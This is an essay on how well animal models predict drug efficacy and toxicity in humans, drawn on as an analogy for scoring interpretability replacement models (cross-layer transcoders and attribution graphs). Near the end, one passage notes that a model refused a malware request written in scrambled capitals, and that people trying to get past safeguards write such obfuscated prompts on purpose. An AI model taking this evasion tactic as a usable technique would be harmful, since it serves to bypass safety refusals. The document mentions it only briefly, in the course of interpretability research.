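Among the caveats, some drugs followed an earlier one of the same class, and others were approved before modern trial requirements. Entwistle and colleagues put the true regulatory success rate for new therapies in this field at 3.6% (95% confidence interval 1.2% to 10.1%). But all 83 drugs had already reached human trials. Most treatments tried in animals never do, so the success rate for all of them is presumably lower.

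However, 3.6% understates how often the animal results held in people. Approval for another condition doesn't show whether a drug helps with the injury, and lack of approval doesn't mean a food supplement failed if it had no route to approval. Only 22 of the drugs have a clear result for the injury in question. Seven were approved, counting approvals with caveats, and 15 failed, so about a third succeeded. That rate is probably too high because it leaves out drugs that developers quietly dropped after disappointing results.

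Reaching a trial was a poor sign of success. The four therapies whose animal studies most often progressed all failed or gave inconclusive results in people. Among the seven approvals, six drugs later raised major safety concerns, according to an analysis that Entwistle and colleagues added after writing their protocol and describe as exploratory.

### Toxicity

Drug developers use animals to test whether a drug is likely to do harm as well as whether it works. A drug goes forward when it shows benefit in animals and no serious toxicity, so the main worry about efficacy tests is a false positive, where the benefit doesn't hold in patients, and the main worry about safety tests is a false negative, where the drug harms patients but didn't seriously harm the animals.

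The best-known safety figure comes from *Concordance of the Toxicity of Pharmaceuticals in Humans and in Animals* (Olson, Betton and colleagues, 2000), which examined 221 cases, reported by 12 companies and involving 150 compounds, in which a drug had turned out to be significantly toxic in people. In 71% of these cases, at least one animal species had shown toxicity in the same organ system. Rodents had shown it in 43% of cases, and other species, mainly dogs, in 63%. Agreement was best for effects on the blood, gut, heart and circulation, and worst for the skin.

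Olson and colleagues started from known human toxicities, so their 71% is a *sensitivity*, the share of those toxicities that animals also showed. Sensitivity doesn't measure false alarms, so a useless test that flagged every drug as toxic would have a sensitivity of 100%.

Monticello, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials*, collected the missing cases as well. They compared animal results for 182 molecules with phase I trials, usually a drug's first tests in people, and reported four measures:

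- sensitivity: animals had shown 48% of the toxicities that appeared in people;
- specificity: where people had no toxicity, animals had none either in 84% of cases;
- positive predictive value: when animals showed toxicity, people did too in 43% of cases;
- negative predictive value: when animals showed none, neither did people in 86% of cases.

They conclude that a clean result in animals strongly predicts a clean result in the clinic. This is less impressive given the base rate. Their four figures imply that human toxicity turned up in only about 20% of the comparisons, so always predicting "no toxicity" would have been right about 80% of the time. A clean animal result raised that to 86%. A toxic result in animals was more informative, raising the chance of human toxicity from 20% to 43%.

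*Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities* (Atkins, George and colleagues, 2020) reports almost the reverse pattern for 108 cancer drugs in phase I trials. The median positive predictive value was 65%, and the median negative predictive value was 50%. The base rate probably explains part of the difference again, because cancer drugs are toxic to people much more often.

Likelihood ratios avoid this problem. The positive ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, is the factor by which a toxic result in animals multiplies the odds of toxicity in people. A ratio of 1 would mean the animal result carried no information. For the 182 molecules, the positive ratio is 0.48/0.16, or 3. The corresponding ratio for a clean result is 0.84/0.52, or about 1.6.

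*A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (Liu and Fan, 2026) calculated such ratios for 7,565 drugs. For broad categories of side effect, positive ratios were mostly low to moderate, though the ratio for infections exceeded 10. The ratios for clean results were mostly close to 1. *A big data approach to the concordance of the toxicity of pharmaceuticals* (Clark and Steger-Hartmann, 2018), which covered 3,290 approved drugs and formulations, had also found that an absence of toxicity in animals was not a good predictor of safety in people. *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests* (2019), a commentary by critics of animal testing, treats this as the decisive weakness, because a clean result allows a drug to proceed to human trials.

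Specific findings carried over much better than vague ones. In Liu and Fan's data, immune-mediated hepatitis had a positive ratio above 300, while the catch-all label "hepatotoxicity" had a ratio of 2.2. The very high ratios deserve some caution. The databases don't record every possible side effect for every drug, so Liu and Fan had to estimate the number of true negatives. Heavily studied drugs may also have more reports in both animals and people, which would make animal and human results look more closely related than they are.

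All of these figures lack human results for most drugs that looked useless or dangerous in animals, because developers usually abandon such drugs. More data of the same kind would not fill this gap. Filipova, Fox and colleagues (2026) point out in *Six decades of evidence*, a letter in a continuing dispute about why drugs fail, that the abandoned drugs can't be counted as correct rejections, because some of them might have worked.

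### What a positive result is worth

The base rate matters even more for efficacy, because so few candidates work. Suppose researchers have 1,000 candidate drugs, 20 of which would work in people. In their animal model, 80% of the drugs that would work pass, and so do 20% of those that wouldn't.

| | Works in people | Does not work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in animals | 16 | 196 | 212 |
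| Fails in animals | 4 | 784 | 788 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 212 drugs that pass (7.5%) are real successes. The model is right about 80% of the good drugs and 80% of the bad ones, but most of its passes are wrong because there are so many more bad drugs than good ones.

In general, if $b$ is the share of candidates that work, $s$ the share of those that pass, and $f$ the share of the others that pass, then the positive predictive value is

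$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

Cutting the share of bad drugs that pass from 20% to 5% reduces the false passes from 196 to 49, so 16 of 65 passes are real, or 25%. Raising the share of good drugs that pass would help far less. If all 20 good drugs passed but 20% of the bad ones still did too, 20 of 216 passes would be real, or 9%.

In an easier field, where half of the 1,000 candidates worked, the same model would pass 400 good drugs and 100 bad ones, so 80% of the drugs it passed would work. A low success rate in people is therefore not enough to show that an animal model is bad. In the original example, the model raised the share of working drugs from 2% to 7.5%, which is a real improvement. Nobody knows how many drug candidates would have worked in the first place, so an approval rate such as 5% is not enough to judge a model.

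### Better proxies or more candidates

A drug company that wants more successes can test more candidates or look for a proxy that predicts human results better. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a mathematical model to compare the two approaches. They wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, while the tools for finding drugs became far faster and cheaper.

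In their model each candidate has two scores, $Y$ on the proxy and $R$ on the outcome that really matters, such as success in people. Across all candidates the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve, with both scores standardised and a correlation of $\rho$ between them. This correlation is the proxy's predictive validity. A candidate passes if $Y$ reaches a threshold $y_t$, and it is a true success if $R$ reaches a threshold $r_t$, so

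$$\mathrm{PPV} = \frac{P(Y \ge y_t \text{ and } R \ge r_t)}{P(Y \ge y_t)}.$$

The number of candidates enters through $y_t$. A company that can screen 10,000 candidates for each one it takes forward can limit itself to the top 1 in 10,000, and if it can screen 100,000, it can be ten times as selective.

Suppose one candidate in a hundred is good enough to succeed in people, the correlation is 0.4, and the company takes the top 1 in 10,000. The formula gives a positive predictive value of about 21%. Screening ten times as many candidates raises this to 28%. Raising the correlation to 0.5 instead raises it to 35%.

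Scannell and Bosley found that, over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation by 0.1 helped more than screening ten times as many candidates. But if the company starts by taking only the top 1 in 100, the tenfold increase in screening does slightly better (14% against 13%). Scannell and Bosley suspect that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a 0.1 change in correlation as noise and regard a tenfold increase in screening as a major advance.

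Screening more candidates helps very little when the proxy is poor, because it mostly finds drugs that score well on the proxy rather than drugs that work in people. With a correlation of 0.1 and the other numbers as before, going from 10,000 candidates to 100,000 raises the positive predictive value only from 2.6% to 3.0%. Interpretability researchers could make the same mistake if they automated the tracing of attribution graphs before finding out how well the graphs predict the original model's behaviour.

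Adding more tests doesn't necessarily make up for a weak one. In one comparison, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 with the human outcome required testing 14 candidates for each true success. Three tests in a row, each with a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and with one another, required 70 and still passed a larger share of bad candidates. Two proxies may agree only because they share a fault, and a second test can even make selection worse if it agrees closely with the first but poorly with the human outcome.

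The model is highly simplified. Scannell and Bosley assumed that one correlation describes the whole range of candidates, including the extreme scorers that companies choose, and that each decision depends only on whether a candidate scores above a threshold. When they tried other distributions, the results were often similar but sometimes different. They did not measure $\rho$ for any real animal model. The calculation therefore shows how much predictive validity *could* matter, but not how much of the decline in drug development it explains.

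They hypothesize that the decline happened because good disease models lead to good treatments and are then no longer needed, which leaves researchers with the diseases whose models are poor. Testing this would require knowing how well each model's results correlate with results in people. That is very difficult to measure in medicine because nobody can give hundreds of unproven drugs to people just to see how well mice predicted the results. In AI interpretability, anyone who has the original model's weights can directly measure how well a replacement model's results correlate with the original's.

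## Why animal results fail in people

Some drugs that fail in people never worked in animals either. The published animal results came from chance or a badly run experiment. These failures of internal validity are not evidence that the animal was a poor proxy.

### Weak experiments

Stroke research has some of the best-documented examples. In most strokes, a clot blocks an artery and the brain tissue beyond it dies. For decades researchers looked for *neuroprotectants*, drugs that would keep this tissue alive. They tested candidates by blocking an artery in a rat or another animal and measuring the volume of dead tissue. In *1,026 Experimental Treatments in Acute Stroke*, O'Collins, Macleod and colleagues (2006) found that 912 of the candidates had never gone beyond animals. In the animal models closest to human stroke, the treatment beat the control in 62% of results. But *Analysis of early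 phase and subsequent phase III stroke studies of neuroprotectants* counts 46 large clinical trials, of which 43 found no difference, two favoured the control group and one favoured the drug.

Part of the explanation is that doctors did not clearly choose the treatments that had worked best in animals. The treatments they tried on patients had protected an average of 31% of the threatened tissue in animals, against 24% for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. For about half of the 114 treatments given to patients, the first report of clinical use came before the first report from this kind of animal model, so the decision to try them can't be blamed on the model's results.

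The one positive trial tested NXY-059, a drug that neutralises free radicals (reactive molecules that damage cells). A second trial, run in 3,306 patients to confirm the benefit, found none. *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (2007) gives an odds ratio of 0.94 for limiting disability, where 1 means no effect.

Macleod and colleagues (2008) reviewed the animal studies in *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia*. Across nine publications and 408 animals, the drug had reduced the volume of dead tissue by 43%. But the reduction was only 20% in studies that reported assigning animals to groups at random, compared with 53% in the others. It was 25% in studies that reported concealing which animals would get the drug, and 54% in those that did not. Both precautions matter because a surgeon who knows that a rat is about to receive the drug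 may unintentionally block its artery a little less thoroughly.

There were only nine publications, so the same few careful studies may account for both contrasts. A 20% reduction is still an effect, so poor design doesn't fully explain why the drug did nothing for patients.

The published studies are also a biased selection of the experiments that laboratories ran. Sena, van der Worp and colleagues (2010), in *Publication Bias in Reports of Animal Stroke Studies Leads to Major Overstatement*, examined 525 sources on 16 stroke treatments and found only ten publications that reported no significant effect on the amount of dead tissue. Imprecise experiments should scatter evenly on both sides of the true effect, so if few fall on the side showing less benefit, some were probably never published. From this imbalance, they estimated that 214 experiments were missing and that including them would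 lower the average benefit from 31% to 24%. These figures are rough because the imbalance can have other causes.

Research on amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, shows how small samples can mislead. The standard proxy is a mouse carrying about 23 copies of a mutated human gene, SOD1. At least 50 publications had described treatments that lengthened the mouse's life, but only one of those drugs, riluzole, had helped patients, extending survival by perhaps two months. In *Design, power, and interpretation of studies in the standard murine model*, Scott, Kranz and colleagues (2008) suspected that most of the published effects were noise.

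They tested this with a simulation. From their records of mice that had never received a drug, they drew animals at random, labeled some "treated" and the others "control", and compared average lifespans. With four mice in each group, 58% of these simulated studies showed a difference of more than 5%. Leaving out mice that had died of something other than ALS, and mice that had lost copies of the gene, reduced this to 36%. Also matching littermates across the groups reduced it to 30%. With these precautions and at least 24 mice per group, such differences almost disappeared, but most published studies had used five to ten.

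Of 81 published effects, 69 were within the range that untreated mice could produce. That alone doesn't prove they were noise, since a real effect can be small too, so Scott and colleagues also repeated some of the experiments with larger and better-matched groups:

| Drug | Published gain in lifespan | Mice per group | Gain on retesting | Mice per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHI-P131 | 49% | 24–28 | 1.9% | 40 |
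| Celecoxib | 25% | 27–28 | 0.5% | 90 |
| Creatine | 19.8% | 12 | 0.7% | 40 |
| Minocycline | 15.8% | 7 | −0.6% | 48 |
| Ceftriaxone | 10.7% | 20 | 1.0% | 63 |
| Riluzole | 10.4% | 8 | 2.0% | 40 |

None of the gains on retesting was statistically significant. Celecoxib, creatine and minocycline had also failed in patients, so for those three drugs the properly run mouse tests matched the results in patients. Riluzole is harder to interpret because its benefit in people is so small that even these larger studies would have missed an equally small benefit in mice.

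Mistakes like these waste money and effort. According to Scientific American, a 2008 study of mice and 44 patients suggested that lithium might slow ALS. Two laboratories later failed to reproduce the mouse result, but clinical trials had already begun, and five trials eventually enrolled more than 1,000 people.

Interpretability researchers can use almost the same simulation. Before interpreting the effect of suppressing a chosen feature, they can suppress randomly picked features and measure how often the model's answer changes.

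### Young animals with an induced disease

A well-run experiment can give the right answer about its animals and still not apply to patients, because the two differ in ways that matter to the treatment. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga (2018), in *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity*, describe many such differences. Stroke research mostly uses young animals, although stroke is largely a disease of old age. Osteoarthritis studies use young animals of normal weight, while clinical trials enrol mainly older people with obesity. Human patients also tend to have several illnesses at once and to take drugs for each.

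The NXY-059 studies give a rough estimate of how testing in healthy animals affects a result. About 77% of the patients in the second trial had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 7% of the animals. The drug reduced the dead tissue by 18% in rats bred to have high blood pressure and by 48% in healthy animals. Bath, Gray and colleagues later reanalysed the data animal by animal in *Effects of NXY-059 in experimental stroke*, adding four unpublished studies. They found that the drug still protected the brain, though they thought bias had probably inflated the effect. They concluded that results in young, healthy male animals predict clinical outcomes poorly.

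Patients were also treated later than animals. Half the animals in the NXY-059 experiments got the drug within about 145 minutes, while patients waited 228 minutes on average. The gap was much wider for tirilazad, another stroke drug. It worked in animals that received it within ten minutes of the stroke, but patients in trials got it within five hours, which is more realistic for people who must first reach a hospital. The patients did not benefit, and *Are researchers moving away from animal models* lists tirilazad among the drugs that increased the risk of death.

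Experiments on multiple sclerosis often have a subtler timing problem. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga point out that researchers commonly treat the animals some days before symptoms appear. A drug could then succeed by preventing the laboratory procedure from causing the disease, which would not help people who already have it. The evidence for K-9 is stronger in this respect, because K-9 reversed damage the mice already had.

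All of these are failures of construct validity. Researchers can fix some of them by using older or sicker animals and starting treatment later, but this costs more, takes longer and causes the animals more suffering. Researchers also have to know which differences matter, and nobody had shown that blood pressure would matter for NXY-059 until the trials were over.

### Species differences: TGN1412 and fialuridine

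TGN1412 was an antibody intended to treat autoimmune disease. It attached to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells, and activated them without the second signal they normally need. In rats, a similar antibody had mainly caused the T cells that restrain immune reactions to multiply. The developers tested TGN1412 in macaques, whose CD28 receptor is almost the same as the human one, and saw no serious harm.

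In March 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received an experimental drug at a dose 500 times smaller than the one found safe in animals. All six soon developed a *cytokine storm*, a flood of the signalling molecules that drive inflammation, and several of their organs failed. All six survived after intensive care.

British government scientists explained in 2010 that the cytokines in people came largely from effector memory T cells, which have met an infection before and react fast when they meet it again. These cells carry CD28 in humans but not in macaques. The developers had found that the receptor matched between the species, but the cells that carry it differ. Howick and colleagues identified this weakness in comparative process tracing.

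Fialuridine, an antiviral drug for hepatitis B, caused harm slowly. Mice, rats, dogs and monkeys had taken it without signs of liver damage. In 1993 the US National Institutes of Health gave it to 15 patients in a trial planned to last six months. After about two months, some of them began to develop liver failure. Seven eventually had severe liver damage; five of them died, and two survived with liver transplants.

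Fialuridine resembles one of the building blocks of DNA. Mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy, were building it into their own DNA. In 2006 researchers at the University of Washington found a likely reason why the drug had not harmed mice. In human cells, a protein that transports such molecules is present in the mitochondrial membrane and lets the drug in. The mouse version doesn't reach that membrane, so much less of the drug gets inside.

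In both cases, the animals and people shared the part of the mechanism that made the drug promising but differed in a part that nobody had thought to check. A larger or better-randomised study in the same animals would only have confirmed that the drugs were safe for those animals.

### The same data, two opposite verdicts

The similarity between a proxy and its target can also depend on how researchers measure it. In the best-known example, a large American team studied how genes respond to severe injury and infection in people. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Lost in Translation* (2021), journal reviewers objected that the team had not shown the same response in mice, so the team looked for it.

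*Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases* (Seok, Warren and colleagues, 2013) compared patients with burns or other injuries, and volunteers given a bacterial toxin, with mice that had similar injuries or toxin exposure. For the genes whose activity changed significantly in people, the changes in the corresponding mouse genes accounted for at most a tenth of the variation in the human changes ($R^2$ between 0.0 and 0.1).

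Two years later, Takao and Miyakawa (2015) reanalysed the same data and changed one word of the title, from "poorly" to "greatly". They included only genes that had changed significantly in *both* species. Among these, the rank correlation between mouse and human changes ranged from 0.43 to 0.68, and 77% to 93% of the genes had moved in the same direction.

Some of the gap is a matter of scale, because $R^2$ is the square of a correlation. Squaring 0.43 and 0.68 gives about 0.18 and 0.46, which is less striking but still well above 0.1. The choice of genes accounts for much of the rest, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 genes change in patients. Of these, 150 also change clearly in mice, 120 of them in the same direction as in people. The other 850 barely move in mice, and random noise pushes half of them up and half down relative to the human change. Then:

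- counting the genes that changed in both species, 120 of 150 agree, or 80%;
- counting all the genes that changed in people, 120 + 425 = 545 of 1,000 agree, or about 55%, which is little better than a coin toss.

Neither calculation contains an error. Takao and Miyakawa excluded all the genes that responded in patients but not in mice, which are the cases where the mouse failed as a proxy. Seok and colleagues kept those genes, but in their analysis, genes for which the mouse data are mostly noise hide a real area of agreement.

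Someone who starts from a mouse experiment needs a third number, the positive predictive value. This is the proportion of genes changed in the mouse that will change the same way in patients. If 400 genes had changed in the mice of the example, it would be 120 in 400, or 30%.

A third analysis, *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research* (2016), blamed the contradiction on subjective filtering of genes. It compared sets of genes that work together in a process, which avoids deciding gene by gene what counts as a change. A later review, *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, summarises the result as support for certain mouse models and not others. This seems the most useful of the three answers, because laboratories use specific mouse models.

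*Lost in Translation* treats the 2013 result as explaining why 150 trials of sepsis drugs developed in mice failed, but the data don't show that. As a comment on the stroke researcher Ulrich Dirnagl's website (2013) noted, the gene data came from blood cells, and the finding doesn't necessarily apply to other tissues or other models. The finding also doesn't show which of the mismatched genes, if any, were relevant to the drugs.

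Researchers face the same choice when they score an AI proxy. If they compare a replacement model with the original only on interventions that clearly affect both, they leave out the interventions that affect only one.

### Are most animal models bound to fail?

Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga accept that researchers can fix poor design and unrepresentative animals, but argue that species differences would remain. The ancestors of mice and people separated around 85 million years ago and have since adapted to different diets, infections and lifespans. Checking that a particular mechanism is the same in both species requires the knowledge about people that the animal study was meant to provide, a problem known as the extrapolator's circle. They conclude that decades of improvement would bring only modest gains, and that the money should go to methods based on human biology, such as *organoids*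 (small three-dimensional cultures of human cells) and *organs-on-chips* (devices in which living cells reproduce some functions of an organ).

Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga's main evidence that better design is not enough comes from stroke. In 1999 a group of academic and industry researchers issued standards for animal studies, known as STAIR, yet by 2012 the success rate had not improved. But few laboratories had followed the standards closely. The NXY-059 studies together met every STAIR criterion, so the drug looked well supported, but only one publication met all the criteria for individual study quality. They acknowledge that poor quality may be part of the reason for the continued failures. We therefore can't tell from the stroke record what would happen if most studies were good.

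A better test is a drug whose animal studies became more rigorous. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Interleukin-1 Receptor Antagonist* reviews animal studies of an anti-inflammatory treatment for stroke. Before 2009, 6% of the publications reported randomisation and 29% reported blinded assessment of the outcome. Afterwards, 88% reported each. The estimated reduction in dead tissue barely changed, from 37.5% to 36%. So more careful animal studies don't always find a smaller effect, and the effect of this drug in animals is probably real. In a trial of 80 stroke patients published in 2018, the drug reduced signs of inflammation in the blood but did not clearly improve recovery. The trial was too small to settle whether the drug works in people, but the result is what Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga would expect.

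More recent evidence from stroke also favours species differences as an explanation. Nerinetide, another neuroprotectant, had reduced brain damage in macaques, which resemble patients more closely than rats do. A trial published in 2020 found no overall benefit, though the drug seemed to help patients who had not received a clot-dissolving medicine that breaks nerinetide down. A second trial, published in 2025, therefore enrolled only patients who had not received that medicine, and again found no benefit. *Mechanism-informed neuroprotection in acute ischemic stroke treated with thrombectomy* (2026) lists nine recent trials of drugs given alongside surgical removal of the clot, and the two nerinetide trials account for almost 2,000 of the 4,420 patients. The drug may still have failed for a reason other than species, such as how soon it reached the brain.

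The case for animal models is strongest where the question is narrow and researchers know the cause of the disease. Scott and colleagues wondered whether the disease in SOD1 mice was so aggressive that only a drug acting directly on SOD1 could help. Tofersen, which reduces production of the SOD1 protein, did lengthen the lives of rodents with the mutated gene. In 2023 US regulators approved it for the few ALS patients who have SOD1 mutations. They relied on a fall in a marker of nerve damage, because the main trial had not shown a clear benefit in patients' functioning after 28 weeks. The SOD1 mouse may be a reasonable surrogate for these patients but a poor one for other people with ALS.

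In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby whose liver could not dispose of ammonia properly because of a genetic mutation. They used a gene editor made for that child, which they had first tested in mice with the same mutation and checked for safety in monkeys. The baby could then eat more protein while taking less medicine. This is one patient with no control group, but the mouse experiments were needed only to test whether the editor could correct a known error in liver cells. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga concede that animal models have had some success with single-gene diseases.

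Tests in better-chosen animals might also have predicted the two safety disasters. In 2014 researchers gave fialuridine to mice whose livers they had largely repopulated with human cells, and the mice developed liver failure. In 2019 another group tested an antibody like TGN1412 in "wildlings", mice that have a laboratory strain's genes but are born to wild mothers and carry their microbes. Ordinary laboratory mice had an increase in the restraining T cells, as the rats had, but the wildlings had an inflammatory reaction closer to that of the volunteers. Some of the apparent difference between species therefore came from the laboratory animals' unusually clean living conditions, which researchers can change.

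However, both groups knew the human result before they chose their mice. Many models could probably reproduce one known disaster, but predicting the next one is harder. Until such models have a track record on drugs whose effects in people are still unknown, they show only that researchers can make mice more like people in a particular respect once they know which respect to improve.

"Bound to fail" is therefore too strong as a general verdict. When a single faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can often check that the animal is like the patient in the respect that matters. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga's pessimism fits the record so far much better for stroke or sepsis, where many processes interact and patients vary.

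The proposed replacements for animal tests are also proxies and need the same checking. Before the 2006 trial, tests on human blood cells had not revealed the danger of TGN1412. Scientists later found that the cells released cytokines when the antibody was fixed to a surface, but not when it was added to the liquid around them.

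## How a replacement model is built and scored

Interpretability researchers build a replacement model from recordings of the target's own activations, whereas biologists mostly have to work with the animals they can get. The researchers can then measure how well the replacement agrees with the target at each layer, in the final answer, and in the graphs they draw. Sometimes one of these scores improves while another gets worse.

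### The cross-layer transcoder

In the simplest kind of transcoder, the *per-layer transcoder* (PLT), each feature reads from and writes to the same layer. Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. They trained CLTs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer research model, and most of their detailed scores are for the small model.

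Let $x^\ell$ be the original model's residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $y^\ell$ the output of its MLP at that layer. The *encoder* works out how active each feature is:

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^\ell\right).$$

Each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}^\ell$ is the direction in the residual stream that one feature detects. JumpReLU keeps a value if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 0.5, 0.6 stays 0.6 and 0.4 becomes 0. Most features are below their thresholds on most tokens.

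The *decoders* turn the active features into a reconstruction of the MLP's output:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), the reconstruction for layer 3, for example, adds up contributions from features that read at layers 1, 2 and 3. A feature has a separate decoder vector for each layer it writes to, so its effect can differ from layer to layer. In a model with $L$ layers, a CLT therefore has roughly $L/2$ times as many decoder parameters as per-layer transcoders (PLTs) with the same number of features.

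The extra decoders are useful because language models often amplify the same information in one layer after another. PLTs need a new feature for each repetition, while a CLT can cover them all with one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLT graph had a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. The shorter version is much easier to read, but if the original model does go through those steps, the CLT graph leaves them out.

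Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss penalises differences from the original MLP outputs:

$$L_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left\| \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \right\|^2.$$

The sparsity penalty discourages the CLT from using many features at once:

$$L_{\mathrm{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \|W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}\| \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right).$$

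Here $N$ is the number of features per layer, $W_{\mathrm{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is all of feature $i$'s decoder vectors joined together, and researchers choose $\lambda$ and $c$. The tanh function rises steeply from zero and levels off near 1, reaching 0.995 at an input of 3. Turning on another feature therefore raises the penalty, but making a strongly active feature even stronger barely changes it. The penalty includes the length of the decoder vectors because training could otherwise avoid it by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoders to compensate.

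### Reconstruction error and the number of active features

*Normalised reconstruction error* is the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, relative to the size of the MLP's output. For the 18-layer model's largest CLT, which had 10 million features, the error was about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. The largest CLT for Haiku, the commercial model, had three times as many features, but its error was nearly twice as high, at 21.7%, with an average of 235 features active per token.

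The error is an average over layers and tokens, so the same score can come from errors spread evenly or concentrated in a few places. It also weights every direction in the output equally, although a large error has no effect on the answer if later layers don't use that direction, and a small one can change the answer if they depend on it. Each layer of the CLT receives the original model's activations during this test, so the score doesn't measure what happens when one layer's errors become part of the next layer's input.

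Ameisen and colleagues aimed for a number of active features in the low hundreds to keep the graphs readable, so the average of 88 active features is not an estimate of how many concepts the original model uses at once.

Neither number measures whether people understand the features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, as a real "say 'during'" feature would be. They found only features that were active on some of the prompts. Features tended to become more specific as the CLT grew, so a larger CLT can improve reconstruction but make the features less convenient to work with. Labels can also be wrong. Working from examples of text, the researchers labelled one arithmetic feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represented only a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They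 caught the mistake by checking the feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but a feature for harmful requests can't be checked this way because nobody can list every possible harmful request.

### Running the replacement model

Researchers also run the full replacement model, with $\hat{y}^\ell$ in place of every MLP's output, and compare its most likely next token with the original model's. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the tokens matched on 50% of a varied set of prompts.

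A replacement model that gives the original's answer 50% of the time is a poor stand-in, although 50% is far above chance for a model that chooses among many thousands of tokens. Ameisen and colleagues call this a "hard" evaluation because one error anywhere in the computation can spoil the output.

Top-token agreement is also rather crude. If the original model gives "cat" 41% and "dog" 40%, a tiny change can reverse their order and count as a failure. If the original gives "cat" 95% and the replacement gives it 30%, they still agree as long as the replacement gives no other token more than 30%. Researchers can instead compare the whole set of probabilities with the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities and grows as they differ more.

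### The local replacement model

A model that is wrong half the time is a shaky basis for explaining any particular answer. For each prompt they want to study, researchers therefore build a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. They freeze the attention patterns at their recorded values, along with the denominators that the model uses to rescale the residual stream.
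3. At each MLP layer, they work out what the transcoder got wrong, $\varepsilon^\ell = y^\ell - \hat{y}^\ell$, and add this error to the transcoder's output as a constant.

On that prompt, the local model must match the original. Its first MLP layer outputs $\hat{y}^1 + \varepsilon^1 = y^1$, the same as the original layer's output. The next layer therefore receives the correct input, and its own error term corrects its output. The same holds for each later layer, up to the final answer.

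The local model would match the original model on the chosen prompt with any transcoders, because the error terms make up the difference. If the transcoders always output zero, each error term would equal the original MLP's full output recorded on that prompt, and the local model would still give the right answer. Exact agreement on that prompt is therefore no evidence that the features are good.

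The error terms stop mistakes from building up, so researchers can study every feature at the strength it has when it reads the original model's own activations. Freezing the attention patterns and denominators leaves each feature's threshold as the only nonlinear step, so the contributions of earlier features to a later one simply add up. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a complicated function at one point and drifts away from it elsewhere. Intervention tests measure how far the local model drifts from the original when researchers change its activations.

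### The attribution graph

The attribution graph for a prompt has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the errors and the likeliest output tokens. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\mathrm{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{\!\top} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\mathrm{enc},t}^{\ell_t}.$$

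The activation $a_s$ is how active the source is on this prompt. The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is how much each unit of that activity raises or lowers the target's value before the threshold. Researchers calculate the weight by tracing the source's output at each layer through the residual stream and the frozen attention (the matrix $J$), then measuring how much of it lies along the target's input direction. A source with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1. A feature's value before the threshold is the sum of all the contributions to it.

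In one worked example, the 18-layer model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the invented acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter, then leads to features for saying "DAG". Three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts, and the researchers grouped them by hand because only the initial D mattered here. "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

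This can remove the most interesting part of an explanation. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word. The reason is presumably that "Aunt" came just before it. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity sometimes matters. For example, Haiku has features for declining to answer, and it answers questions about familiar people partly because other features suppress those features.

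Error nodes have edges going out but none coming in, so an explanation stops wherever it reaches one. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The prompt was unlike the text the CLT was trained on, and people trying to get past a model's safeguards often write such prompts on purpose.

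### Scoring a graph

The *replacement score* and the *completeness score* measure how much of a graph is made up of features and how much is error. To compute them, researchers ignore the signs of the edge weights and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length.

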